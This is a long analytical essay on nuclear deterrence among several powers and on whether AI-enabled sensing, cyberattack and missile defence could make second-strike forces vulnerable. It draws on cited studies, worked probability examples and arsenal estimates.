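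| 2 | 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 14% | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 39% | 60 |
| 9 | 36 | 83% | 504 |

The 0.1 per cent figure is invented, and treating all pairs alike exaggerates the growth in risk. Britain and France do not threaten each other, nor do Israel and India. Perhaps seven of today's 36 pairs are serious rivalries: the United States with Russia, China and North Korea; Russia with Britain and France; and India with Pakistan and China. At the same rate, seven pairs would have a 30 per cent chance of at least one nuclear war in 50 years.

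The risk of a purely technical accident grows with the number of arsenals, which rises more slowly than the number of pairs of nuclear powers. Misreading is a bigger problem because third parties see moves aimed at somebody else. If the United States puts its bombers on alert to warn Russia, China sees the alert too. American land-based missiles fired at North Korea would pass over Russia, and Russian officers would have only minutes to work out where they were going.

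Waltz replied that extra nuclear rivals complicate an attacker's calculations and so make it more careful. That may be true, but caution would have to grow quickly to offset the growing number of pairs. When a third power joins two others, one pair becomes three, so the average risk per pair has to fall by two-thirds to keep the total risk the same. With nine powers there are 36 pairs, and the average risk has to fall by 97 per cent. Brito and Intriligator (1996), in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, made a similar point about individual states. Predicting whether another nuclear power would make deliberate nuclear war more or less likely requires estimating how much each state's chance of starting one would change, and most models in economics and political science cannot do this. They thought that accidents and other inadvertent behaviour probably mattered more.

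Waltz also expected uncertainty about blame to restrain weak states. A nuclear-armed Libya, he wrote, would have to be careful even in its rhetoric, because the victim of an anonymous attack might accuse Libya and strike it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows how such uncertainty can also weaken deterrence. In its model, one defender faces several possible attackers and receives only a noisy signal of whether anyone attacked and who it was. The defender benefits from retaliating against the guilty state and loses by hitting an innocent one. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others become more aggressive too.

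For example, suppose the defender retaliates against any state it thinks at least 40 per cent likely to be guilty. If there are two equally likely suspects, both have to fear retaliation. If one becomes three times as likely to attack as the other, the less aggressive state is only 25 per cent likely to be guilty, so it can attack unpunished. Baliga and colleagues show that better detection can weaken deterrence if the additional attacks it reveals are hard to attribute.

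Cyberattacks can be hard to trace. In the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, for example, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses. Nuclear attacks are usually easier to trace, because a missile launched from a silo can be traced to its launch site. But it may be unclear who launched a missile from a submarine in mid-ocean, or who carried out a cyberattack on an early-warning system. If there were only two nuclear powers, each would at least know whom to suspect first.

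### How coalitions return

When a state can already threaten enough retaliation to deter an attack, its allies' arsenals add little to that threat, but two states attacking together can destroy more of a rival's arsenal than either could alone. If state A has 400 warheads and state B can destroy 60 per cent of them, 160 survive an attack by B alone. If state C can also destroy 60 per cent, and whether it destroys a given warhead is independent of whether B does, only 64 survive a joint attack.

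The result depends heavily on that independence. If B and C can both find only the same 240 warheads, perhaps because those are in fixed silos, C's help makes no difference and 160 survive. If B is good at finding submarines and C at finding trucks, they may be able to divide the targets and leave no warheads.

Sixty-four warheads are ample if A wants only to punish its attackers. It could fire 32 at each, and hardly any government would accept losing 32 cities to disarm a rival. This is the minimum-deterrence view, and Waltz's argument requires nothing more. But A may also want to destroy its rivals' remaining weapons to limit the damage to its own cities. If B and C each have 100 missiles left in silos, and A must use two warheads per silo, it needs 400 warheads to hit them all. Its 64 would cover only 32 of the 200 silos. An attack by only one rival would leave A with 160 warheads. Even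 to have that many left after a joint attack, A would have to start with 1,000.

The two standards also lead to different arms races. Three states can all have enough survivable weapons to punish an attack, but they cannot all match their two rivals combined. If A has at least B + C, and B has at least A + C, adding the two conditions gives

A + B ≥ A + B + 2C

which is possible only if C has no weapons. Two powers can both be satisfied with parity. Three powers that each want to match the other two together can never all be satisfied.

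Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age* argues that a system with three great nuclear powers would be much less stable than one with two, because the risk of an arms race would be greater and the incentives to use nuclear weapons in a crisis would be stronger. The arithmetic supports the warning about arms races if each government compares its arsenal with those of both rivals combined. For the warning about crises to hold, one power must also be able to come close to disarming another.

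A joint attack would also be hard to organise. A might fire all its surviving warheads at one attacker, so B and C would each want the other to take the lead. Both would use up weapons on A and then have to face each other, and whichever had kept more in reserve would have the advantage. In Wagner's three-power model, a similar rivalry between the attackers protects the weakest state. But A cannot count on that rivalry, and military planners tend to prepare for what their opponents could do together.

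### Three-person duels and other models

Game theorists have studied a simplified version of this problem called a truel, a duel among three people. *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, by Amengual and Toral, focuses on a version in which each shooter is chosen at random. The shooter picks a target and hits it with a fixed probability. Players cannot form alliances, and they continue until only one is alive.

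Suppose A always hits, B hits 80 per cent of the time and C 50 per cent. If they pick their targets at random, their chances of winning are proportional to their accuracy, at 43, 35 and 22 per cent. But each player does better by shooting at the more accurate of its two opponents. B and C therefore shoot at A, A shoots at B, and nobody shoots at C.

A is the first to die with probability 1.3/2.3, or 57 per cent; otherwise B dies first. C always reaches the final duel, where it beats B with probability 0.5/1.3 and A with probability 0.5/1.5. Overall, C, the worst shot, wins most often, at 36 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for B and 29 per cent for A.

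The best shot's chances depend on the number of players. When Amengual and Toral had players of every level of accuracy play each other in threes, the best shots won most often. With more than three players, more of them aim at the best shot, and in the four-player simulations the most accurate player tended to die first.

A weak player may do better still by not shooting. *Quantum two and three person duels* gives a non-quantum example in which Alice hits a third of the time, Bob hits two-thirds of the time, and Charles never misses. If they shoot in that order, Alice should fire her first shot into the air. Bob and Charles then shoot at each other, and she gets the first shot at whoever is left. This gives her a 40 per cent chance of survival, compared with 31 per cent if she starts by aiming at Charles. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) quotes the computer scientist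 Donald Knuth's observation that a player who passes gives an opponent no reason to shoot back in self-defence.

In a duel among three perfect shots who take turns, nobody wants to fire first, because whoever kills one opponent is then killed by the other. With only two, the first to fire wins. A third nuclear power may therefore make the world safer if no state's weapons can survive a first strike. A state that disarms one rival still has to face the other, whose weapons deter the attack as the victim's own second-strike force otherwise would.

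If victims can always fire back, all the players should hold their fire, whether there are two of them or ten. Truels, or three-way duels, are therefore most relevant to nuclear powers whose forces are vulnerable to a first strike. Among such powers, being the strongest can be dangerous, since a state that threatens to disarm both its rivals gives them a common enemy.

Other models allow alliances. Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, call a network of alliances stable if it meets three conditions:

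- No country is vulnerable to a successful attack.
- No two countries could make a successful attack possible by forming a new alliance.
- Every alliance is necessary, because a country that dropped it would become vulnerable.

They prove that without trade, no network of alliances can meet all three, however military strength is distributed. Countries drop allies they do not need, which leaves them vulnerable to new coalitions, including coalitions of their own allies. If every country had nuclear weapons, the system could be stable, but only without alliances, because a country that can defend itself against all the others does not need an ally.

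This is the purest form of the substitution argument, but it does not closely match the world since 1945. The average country had 2.5 alliances between 1816 and 1950 and 10.5 between 1951 and 2003. The chance that an alliance would still exist five years later rose from about 70 to 95 per cent. Jackson and Nei attribute these changes to trade, which gives countries an economic reason to keep allies and to avoid attacking them. Their data do not refute the nuclear result, because most countries have no nuclear weapons and still need protection.

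If several states shared a deterrent, they would also have to agree on when to use it. No coalition has such an arrangement today. NATO's nuclear members extend protection to the others, but NATO has no nuclear force of its own that its members can jointly decide to launch. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models a coalition that decides by weighted voting whether to retaliate.

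A simple case shows why the voting rule matters. Five members each vote to retaliate with 80 per cent probability after a real attack and 5 per cent after a false alarm, independently of one another. If the vote must be unanimous, they retaliate after only 33 per cent of real attacks. If any one member can decide, they retaliate after almost every real attack, but also after 23 per cent of false alarms. Majority voting does much better, with retaliation after 94 per cent of real attacks and 0.1 per cent of false alarms. That advantage would shrink if all five relied on the same faulty radar.

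### The United States, Russia and China

In 2022 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, said that the world was already "a three-party nuclear near peer reality", a remark that the Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022) quotes. In numbers of warheads, the three powers are still far apart. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), gives these estimates for January 2026, leaving out retired warheads:

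| State | Deployed | In storage | Total stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 |

China is closer to parity in missiles. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that it already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. It has built three large fields of missile silos, and the Pentagon believes it has loaded more than 100 missiles into them. China still keeps nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers. Kristensen and Korda think that the few warheads it may have deployed, and an early-warning system now in development, are meant to strengthen its ability to strike back.

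The size of China's nuclear arsenal in 2035 is uncertain. In 2022 the Pentagon projected about 1,500 warheads by then. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) still uses that figure, but the Pentagon has left it out of its last three annual reports. The Pentagon still expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) think the Pentagon simply extended the growth rate of 2019–2023. To reach either figure, China would need to add about 90 warheads a year. It added roughly 100 a year between 2020 and 2024, but SIPRI's estimate of its arsenal rose by only 20 during 2025.

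The supply of fissile material also limits China's arsenal. China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, but would have to produce more to go far beyond that. Two new breeder reactors could supply more plutonium, though China says they are for civilian use.

Past forecasts have missed in both directions. In 1984 American military intelligence projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, yet in 2020 the Pentagon's estimate was still in the low 200s. But Schneider (2026) points out in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* that General Anthony Cotton, Richard's successor, said in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous estimate. Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the present American stockpile, and Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that China's expansion will lead to parity.

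Meanwhile, the limits on the two largest arsenals have ended. New START, the 2010 treaty that held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. (SIPRI's figures for deployed warheads are higher partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.) The two countries' official data exchange ended with the treaty. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, both governments seem poised to deploy more weapons.

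Whether the United States needs more nuclear weapons depends largely on what it wants them to do. Suppose Russia and China together destroyed every American missile silo, bomber base and submarine in port. Eight submarines at sea, with about 90 warheads each, would still have some 720, enough to destroy the main cities of both countries. But aiming two warheads at each of the roughly 320 silos in China's new missile fields would take about 640, leaving only about 80 for Russia's land-based missiles and all other targets.

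Advocates of a larger American arsenal want to be able to threaten both Russia's and China's forces. They also worry that a war with one would leave the United States too little to deter the other. That scenario seems more plausible than a joint surprise attack, since it requires no agreement between Moscow and Beijing. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Tim Morrison, a national security official in Trump's first administration, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the American arsenal's outdated condition already threatened its ability to deter.

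An article from the Atlantic Council calls the present policy of aiming only at military targets "a costly fiction". It argues that a massive American retaliatory strike would hit cities and kill millions of civilians anyway, while the list of military targets raises the number of warheads the United States thinks it needs. The article proposes keeping military targets for some scenarios and threatening cities in the most extreme ones, which might avoid an arms race among the three powers. This proposal addresses the fear of a disarming attack better than the fear of a limited nuclear war over an ally, in which a president might want an option other than destroying cities and inviting the destruction of his own.

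The quickest way to enlarge the U.S. nuclear force is to put stored warheads on existing missiles. The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* notes that a Trident submarine missile can carry up to 14 warheads, depending on their type, but usually carries fewer. Adding warheads to the 400 silo-based Minuteman missiles would take longer, because at least some need refitting.

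Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START, told the same Senate hearing that Russia could load its own stored warheads very rapidly. She wanted the United States to accept a Russian offer to observe the treaty's limits for another year. Her argument involves all three powers, because warheads that the United States adds to cover Chinese silos can also reach Russian ones. Russia therefore has a reason to respond even if the United States adds them only because of China. In *Russia and China in the Great Strategic Triangle*, Luchina (2025) expects the resulting arms race to differ fundamentally from the Cold War's and to be extremely hard to stop.

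American officials also cite this three-way rivalry to argue against renewing the old treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said in February that a treaty "with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate in 2026", RFE/RL reported. But it is hard to say what limits a three-way treaty should set. An equal limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would let China deploy two and a half times as many as it owns, while a freeze at present levels would leave it with a permanently smaller arsenal than the other two. Equal limits would also dissatisfy Americans who want to match Russia and China combined. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, September 2026) says that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since the old treaty lapsed.

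## Could AI make nuclear forces vulnerable to a first strike?

A second-strike force protects a country only while enough of its weapons can survive a first strike, receive a launch order and reach their targets. In 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, the critics of the nuclear revolution, worked out how the United States might destroy Russia's arsenal in a surprise attack. In 2017 they argued that technology was making hidden weapons easier to find. In 2018 Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn examined how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war in a RAND paper. These works predate AI systems that can do much of an engineer's job, which have since changed the argument.

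Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a large lead in AI might be able to disarm its rivals from the mid-2030s. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are more doubtful. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, they described three ways to defeat a second-strike force. An attacker could destroy all the weapons, disable the command and control system, or build missile defences that stop whatever survives.

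### Is the obstacle cost or physics?

According to Pimpale, an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power must destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos before the victim can launch on warning, which means firing on sensor evidence before any warhead has landed. The attacker must also intercept the missiles that escape, and its leaders must overcome their reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all. Pimpale thinks the military tasks are physically possible but have always cost too much at the necessary scale.

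In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor initially costs $10 million. The defender must spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends, which makes missile defence a losing strategy. If AI did most of the design, integration and paperwork, the interceptor might cost only $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million. The cost-exchange ratio would then favour the defender by ten to one.

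That example requires prices to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale's general forecast is a tenfold fall, which would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. Even a tenfold fall is hard to justify from the company accounts he cites. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American launch companies, research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, 31 to 51 per cent of the costs would remain, so prices would fall only twofold or threefold.

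The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and bought-in parts. Pimpale's example is the star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing. One can cost over $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand, because the maker must spread design and testing costs over few units. Savings like this are plausible for electronics but less so for propellant and welding.

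The argument also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale puts America's present lead over China in AI at about seven months. If AI steadily cut everyone's costs tenfold over five years, a country seven months behind would pay only about 31 per cent more than the leader for the same equipment. It would have to be five years behind to pay ten times as much. Pimpale expects a lead to widen once AI helps to develop better AI, and his conclusion depends heavily on that happening.

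His case is helped by the fact that the attacker's missile defence only has to stop the missiles that survive the first strike. If the strike destroys 95 per cent of the missiles on the ground, the defender has to buy twenty, at $1 million each, for every one that survives. A reliable interceptor would then be worth buying even at $10 million. So the price of interceptors matters less than whether the attacker can find the missiles.

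### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find, and each may carry as many as 200 warheads. Radio and radar waves hardly penetrate seawater, modern submarines make very little noise, and commercial shipping is making the oceans noisier. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

AI could detect submarines by combining sonar, magnetic and satellite signals too faint for human analysts to notice. Pimpale suggests also using large constellations of two kinds of satellite. One kind would carry synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud, and can sometimes pick up the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. The other would carry lidar, which measures depth with pulses of light and, he says, can reveal even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface.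 Underwater drones would then follow each submarine the satellites found.

In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) accepts that radar can detect such surface effects in certain conditions, but he knows of no available evidence that it can reliably search for and track submarines moving slowly at great depth in the open ocean. Pimpale is also more cautious in his longer study than in his article. He acknowledges that lidar cannot penetrate cloud or sea ice, that wakes are easiest to detect when a submarine is shallow or fast, and that no single method would be decisive. He suggests that an attacker could wait for good weather, but the attacker would need clear skies over every patrol area at about the same time.

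A satellite sighting also goes out of date quickly. Pimpale says a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a modern submarine within 2.25 miles. At five knots, a submarine can leave that range in less than half an hour, and a day later it could be anywhere in an area of about 45,000 square nautical miles.

Drones that search for submarines also have difficulties. Most have little endurance, and diesel engines give them range but make them noisy. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, passive sonar, which only listens, has to be large to hear faint sounds at long range. Small vehicles are better suited to active sonar, which sends out pulses and listens for echoes. But a submarine can usually hear those pulses from much further away than the searcher can hear the echo, so it has time to move away.

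Stefanick's deeper objection is statistical, and better hardware does not remove it. A search system may have to decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether it has detected a submarine or only noise. If it makes a million decisions an hour and mistakes noise for a submarine once in every 100,000, it will report ten false detections an hour. Operators can make the system less sensitive, but then it will miss more real submarines. Better algorithms reduce this trade-off but do not eliminate it.

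Movement adds a second uncertainty. If a sensor detects everything within its range, and sweeps a whole area in time T, it is sure to find a stationary target. A submarine can wander into water that the searcher has already covered. If it moves at random, the usual approximation for the chance of having found it by time t is

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

The chance of finding a given submarine is 63 per cent after one full sweep and 95 per cent after three. To have a 99 per cent chance of finding all eight submarines in a fleet, the searcher would need nearly seven sweeps, and would have to keep track of the first seven submarines until it found the eighth. This calculation favours the searcher because it leaves out false alarms and evasion by the submarines.

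Countries would try to keep their submarines hidden. Winter-Levy mentions jamming, false sensor data and decoys as simple as an underwater loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine. Russia and China also keep their missile submarines in protected waters near home, where they can use the same new sensors and drones to find American forces hunting them. Stefanick thinks this equipment is easier to install and maintain near one's own coast than across a distant ocean, so new technology should help to protect submarines more than it threatens them. He expects them to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond.

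Technical studies do not all agree that missile submarines will stay hidden. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) looked ahead to the 2050s and warned in its subtitle that the task of hiding them from new detection methods "may be insuperable". Stefanick's forecast covers a different period, so both could be right. Pimpale responds to Stefanick that his forecast assumes both sides improve their technology in parallel, whereas AI might put one side many years ahead. That side could then gain decades of ordinary progress in sensing while the other was still operating submarines designed for the old conditions.

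### Mobile launchers and silos

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on trucks, which are much easier to find than submarines. Commercial radar satellites can already image a moving truck. They pass over a given place only about every 30 minutes, but in 2028 the United States plans to launch the first satellites of a constellation meant for continuous tracking. AI is well suited to picking out launchers from many images, and it can be trained on pictures of the launchers that China parades through Beijing.

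Faster tracking reduces the number of warheads an attacker needs to destroy a mobile missile launcher. Suppose a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour, and a warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres. If half an hour passes between the last sighting and the warhead's arrival, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it was seen, and the attacker needs about 100 warheads to cover that circle. If only ten minutes pass, the attacker needs about 11.

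The countermeasures are cheap, though. Metal netting over a road blocks radar, and opaque fabric over the netting blocks cameras. Drivers can use mountain valleys that side-looking radar can't reach, and in a crisis the defender can shoot down satellites to open gaps in the coverage. Pimpale thinks that a state could put up netting and deploy decoys within months. The attacker might then use lidar to detect exhaust fumes seeping through the netting, and the defender might respond with sealed tunnels or electric trucks. By then, he argues, the defender would have turned a cheap mobile force into something like the expensive shelter networks that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and then abandoned.

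Decoys are useful even if the attacker can see every target. A hundred launchers among 400 convincing fakes present 500 targets, and an attacker with warheads for only 250 would hit only about half of the real launchers. A 2019 War on the Rocks article argued that deception might be AI's "killer app", and Lalwani cites a similar argument by Geist that AI could improve deception enough to offset better surveillance.

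Geist also co-wrote a RAND study of AI and future warfare (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026), which treats hiding versus finding and quantity versus quality as separate competitions. According to ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*, the study's central finding is that a swarm of cheap drones can beat a smaller number of better ones. Decoys link the two competitions, because a side that can make cheap machines in bulk can also hide among them, even if it lags in AI.

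But most launchers stay in known garrisons in peacetime, and many submarines are in port. Pimpale therefore thinks a surprise attack in quiet times would be technically easiest, because the attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea. A government can fix this weakness by keeping more of its forces on patrol, but that costs money and exposes more weapons to accidents.

Silos cannot move, so they depend on strong walls and early warning. Lieber and Press counted 799 aim points in Russia in 2006 and calculated that the United States would need 2,890 warheads to destroy them. That is more than the 1,770 it now deploys, although greater accuracy would reduce the number needed. In 2017 they noted that many countries had shorter-range missiles that landed within about 50 metres of their targets half the time. With that accuracy, five kilotons would destroy a hardened silo, and at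 10 to 15 metres, 0.3 kilotons would be enough.

Smaller warheads might also make leaders more willing to consider an attack. A 1986 simulation of half-megaton strikes on America's silos estimated 2.2 to 14.9 million deaths from fallout. Pimpale thinks that very accurate, low-yield weapons might cut the death toll of a counterforce strike to tens of thousands. That would weaken one of the reasons American leaders gave for rejecting preventive war in the 1950s.

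But a country can launch its silo-based missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A submarine close to the coast can fire on a flatter path and hit inland targets in about ten minutes, while Lieber and Press thought Russia's leaders would need at least 15 to understand the warning and respond. To strike so many targets this way, the attacker would have to bring many submarines close to the coast without the enemy noticing any of them. Pimpale considers that coordination a bigger obstacle than the technology, because the victim could respond to a single leak by sending its launchers and submarines out on patrol.

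### Cutting off the order to fire

An attacker that cannot destroy every weapon might stop the surviving ones from receiving orders. The American command and control system consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI could help an attacker track mobile command posts and aim at airborne ones, but it does little against a bunker 700 metres underground, which the attacker may be unable to destroy even if it knows exactly where the bunker is.

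Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make nuclear forces vulnerable, but also the most uncertain. AI is already good at finding flaws in software, and old military software probably contains many. Keeping a network disconnected from the internet helps, but the Stuxnet virus reached Iranian nuclear equipment on such a network. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair the same flaws, and can run several networks on different software. The attacker would have to keep its access secret for a long time, and could test its malware only on a model of a system it did not fully understand.

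Radio links to submarines are a more definite weakness. The very low frequencies that penetrate seawater need huge transmitters on land, which are easy targets. The United States has aircraft that can take over, but they transmit at about 200 kilowatts, compared with 1.8 megawatts for a land station, and an attacker might drown out their signals. The aircraft have not flown around the clock since 1991, so a surprise attack could catch them on the ground. Buried cables to silos are much harder to cut, and a state can add more of them cheaply.

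Even cutting off all communication with a country's forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. Pimpale accepts that the nuclear powers have ways to replace dead leaders, and guesses that killing them would delay a response by about ten minutes. Killing them would also remove the people who could surrender. Disrupting command therefore helps mainly by giving the attacker more time to destroy silos and launchers.

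### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence is so important to Pimpale's case because it could make up for an attacker's failures elsewhere. If an attacker had to succeed at five independent tasks, with a 90 per cent chance at each, it would succeed at all five only 59 per cent of the time. A defence that could stop several dozen warheads would let the attacker fail at some of the other tasks and still escape retaliation.

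The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors to stop long-range missiles, and each has about a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. Winter-Levy says that a system under discussion might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Pimpale thinks that AI could make defence far cheaper. He expects the price of a ground-based interceptor to fall from about $70 million to $3 million, although an efficient company could probably reach a quarter of the present price without AI. Each interceptor also needs a silo costing about $21 million, and he doubts that AI would make digging and concrete much cheaper, so he would put many interceptors in each battery.

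He estimates that 100,000 interceptors in orbit would cost $20 billion, half for manufacture and half for launch. They would hit missiles soon after launch, before the missiles release their warheads and decoys. His estimate assumes that each interceptor costs $100,000 to make and that launch costs $100 per kilogram, compared with about $1,600 today. American estimates from 1988 for a similar weapon, adjusted for inflation, range from $880,000 to $1.47 million each. At those manufacturing costs and today's launch price, the 100,000 interceptors would cost about $250 billion to $310 billion.

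A country that spends over $800 billion a year on defence could afford even that, so Pimpale's argument could still hold if his figures were badly wrong. But the 1988 estimates were for a weapon that nobody built, and his total leaves out the cost of development, operation and replacement. Much of the saving would also come from reusable rockets, which a rival could develop without the best AI.

Interceptors in orbit are also easy to overwhelm with missiles launched from one place, because only those passing nearby can reach a missile in time. Pimpale estimates that it takes about 10,000 interceptors in orbit to stop one missile, so 100,000 could stop ten launched from the same area. If a submarine launched 16 missiles with eight warheads each, six missiles carrying 48 warheads would get past them.

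Ground-based interceptors would then have to stop those 48. The table assumes a 55 per cent chance for each interceptor, independent of the others.

| Interceptors per warhead | Interceptors needed | Chance that at least one warhead gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | over 99% |
| 4 | 192 | 87% |
| 10 | 480 | 1.6% |
| 11 | 528 | 0.7% |

If interceptors really cost $3 million each, 528 would cost about $1.6 billion, which is cheap for protection against a surviving submarine. But a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool all eleven. Decoy makers can also keep changing their designs and stage misleading missile tests to corrupt the defender's AI training data.

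A lagging state could also bypass the defence. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to attack coastal targets. A state might also smuggle a bomb into enemy territory in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia. Pimpale thinks that sonar and ordinary torpedoes could stop Poseidon. Smuggling is harder to rule out, because the attacker would have to be sure before striking that nobody had hidden a bomb in its territory.

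### One discovery that exposes every submarine

Like the American tap on the Soviet navy's cable, an AI breakthrough in sensing could expose many submarines at once, so their chances of survival would not be independent. For example, an attacker might have an independent 14 per cent chance of finding each submarine in a fleet of eight. Against a second fleet of eight, the chance of finding each submarine is usually 10 per cent, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the attacker has made a breakthrough that raises it to 99 per cent.

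| | Average chance of finding a given submarine | Chance of finding all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 14% | about 1 in 5 million |
| A possible shared breakthrough | 14% | about 1 in 22 |

A navy that looked only at the average danger to each submarine would think the two fleets equally safe. The attacker also has the advantage of knowing whether it has made the breakthrough. If it has, its chance of finding all eight submarines is 92 per cent. Adding more submarines of the same type would help only a little, since the attacker would still have an 85 per cent chance of finding all of a fleet of sixteen.

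A nuclear force is much better protected if its weapons are hidden in different ways, because a new method of detecting submarine wakes would not reveal a missile truck under a net. This is an old argument for keeping land-based missiles and bombers as well as submarines. *Minimum Deterrence* (2014), a study that the US defence department has released, has a section on what would happen if a small deterrent force relied on submarines that were vulnerable. Britain, for example, has only submarine-launched nuclear weapons.

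The attacker's systems can share a weakness too. If the attacker uses one AI model to identify every launcher, a disguise that fools the model once may fool it everywhere. The false alarms Stefanick describes and the deception Geist describes therefore threaten the attacker just as a sensing breakthrough threatens the defender. However, the attacker may learn of its mistake only when the defender retaliates.

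### Would a leader trust the machine?

Lalwani asks what an American president would do if officials said that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, and nobody could test the claim by rehearsing against real submarines and launchers. Even if he believed it, he would have to order hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear strikes based on that claim. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did, but did not use them to disarm it.

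This distrust protects the other side well, since in the earlier model even a 1 per cent risk of retaliation was enough to deter. If the president thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the AI has missed something or that the enemy has deceived it, an attack is too risky, whatever confidence the system reports. In a crisis the same doubt may not deter an attack, because a leader who expects the other side to strike first will accept a much higher risk.

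Leaders may also trust AI too much. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) describes early "hype periods" in which people think a technology works better than it does and stop looking for its errors. Later, users may distrust a system that has become reliable. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument is more reassuring about this later period than about the early one.

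How close to perfect a first strike must be is partly a political question. Jervis and Waltz would have seen little use in destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal, but American policy has long put more weight on limiting damage. AI that could destroy most of a rival's weapons would therefore matter to American planners even if it could not destroy them all. It might also make American threats in a crisis more believable, which is one reason the rival would act before the AI became perfect.

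### When states only believe they are vulnerable

A government that merely fears a disarming strike has reason to build more weapons, send them out on patrol and prepare to fire sooner. Pimpale expects governments to react this way before anyone has finished building the satellites and interceptors he describes. These reactions could preserve deterrence against a deliberate attack while making accidental war more likely.

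Some states are already moving towards launch on warning. In 2024 Russia announced that reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft or missiles that were crossing its border could justify nuclear use. A Chinese military document says that China could retaliate after confirming a launch against it but before the warheads land. American officials have been warier. In 1997 a senior official on the National Security Council said that American policy was to confirm detonations before retaliating.

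A state that plans to launch its missiles on warning of an attack could start a nuclear war over a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. If a country had one comparable alarm every ten years and its leaders fired in response to one in fifty, the chance of an accidental nuclear launch over 50 years would be about 10 per cent. A state might accept that risk if it thought a disarming strike was more likely, even if it had greatly overestimated the attacker's abilities.

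A state that fears losing its leaders may also automate retaliation. The Soviet Perimeter system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected them and communications with the leadership had failed, it would pass launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. Accounts differ on how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, but in most of them a person makes the final decision. A retired Soviet general recalled that planners had considered a fully automatic system and judged the risk of accidental war too great.

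Automation may also tempt states because it could make their nuclear threats more believable. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue that a leader can gain credibility by handing part of the decision to a machine, because fear would not stop a machine from carrying out a suicidal threat. They asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to take certain military actions. Some read an ambiguous threat, and others read an explicit nuclear threat, either with or without an automated launch system behind it.

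Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and more effective than ambiguous ones. All three studies also gave some evidence, though somewhat inconsistent, that automation made threats even more credible or effective. Members of the public, but not the politicians, thought an automated system was more likely to cause accidental nuclear use. An automated threat also made the public more willing to increase military spending than an ambiguous threat did. The studies used an imaginary crisis and concern coercion more than retaliation after a first strike. Still, they suggest that a state could gain from automation even if its second-strike force were secure.

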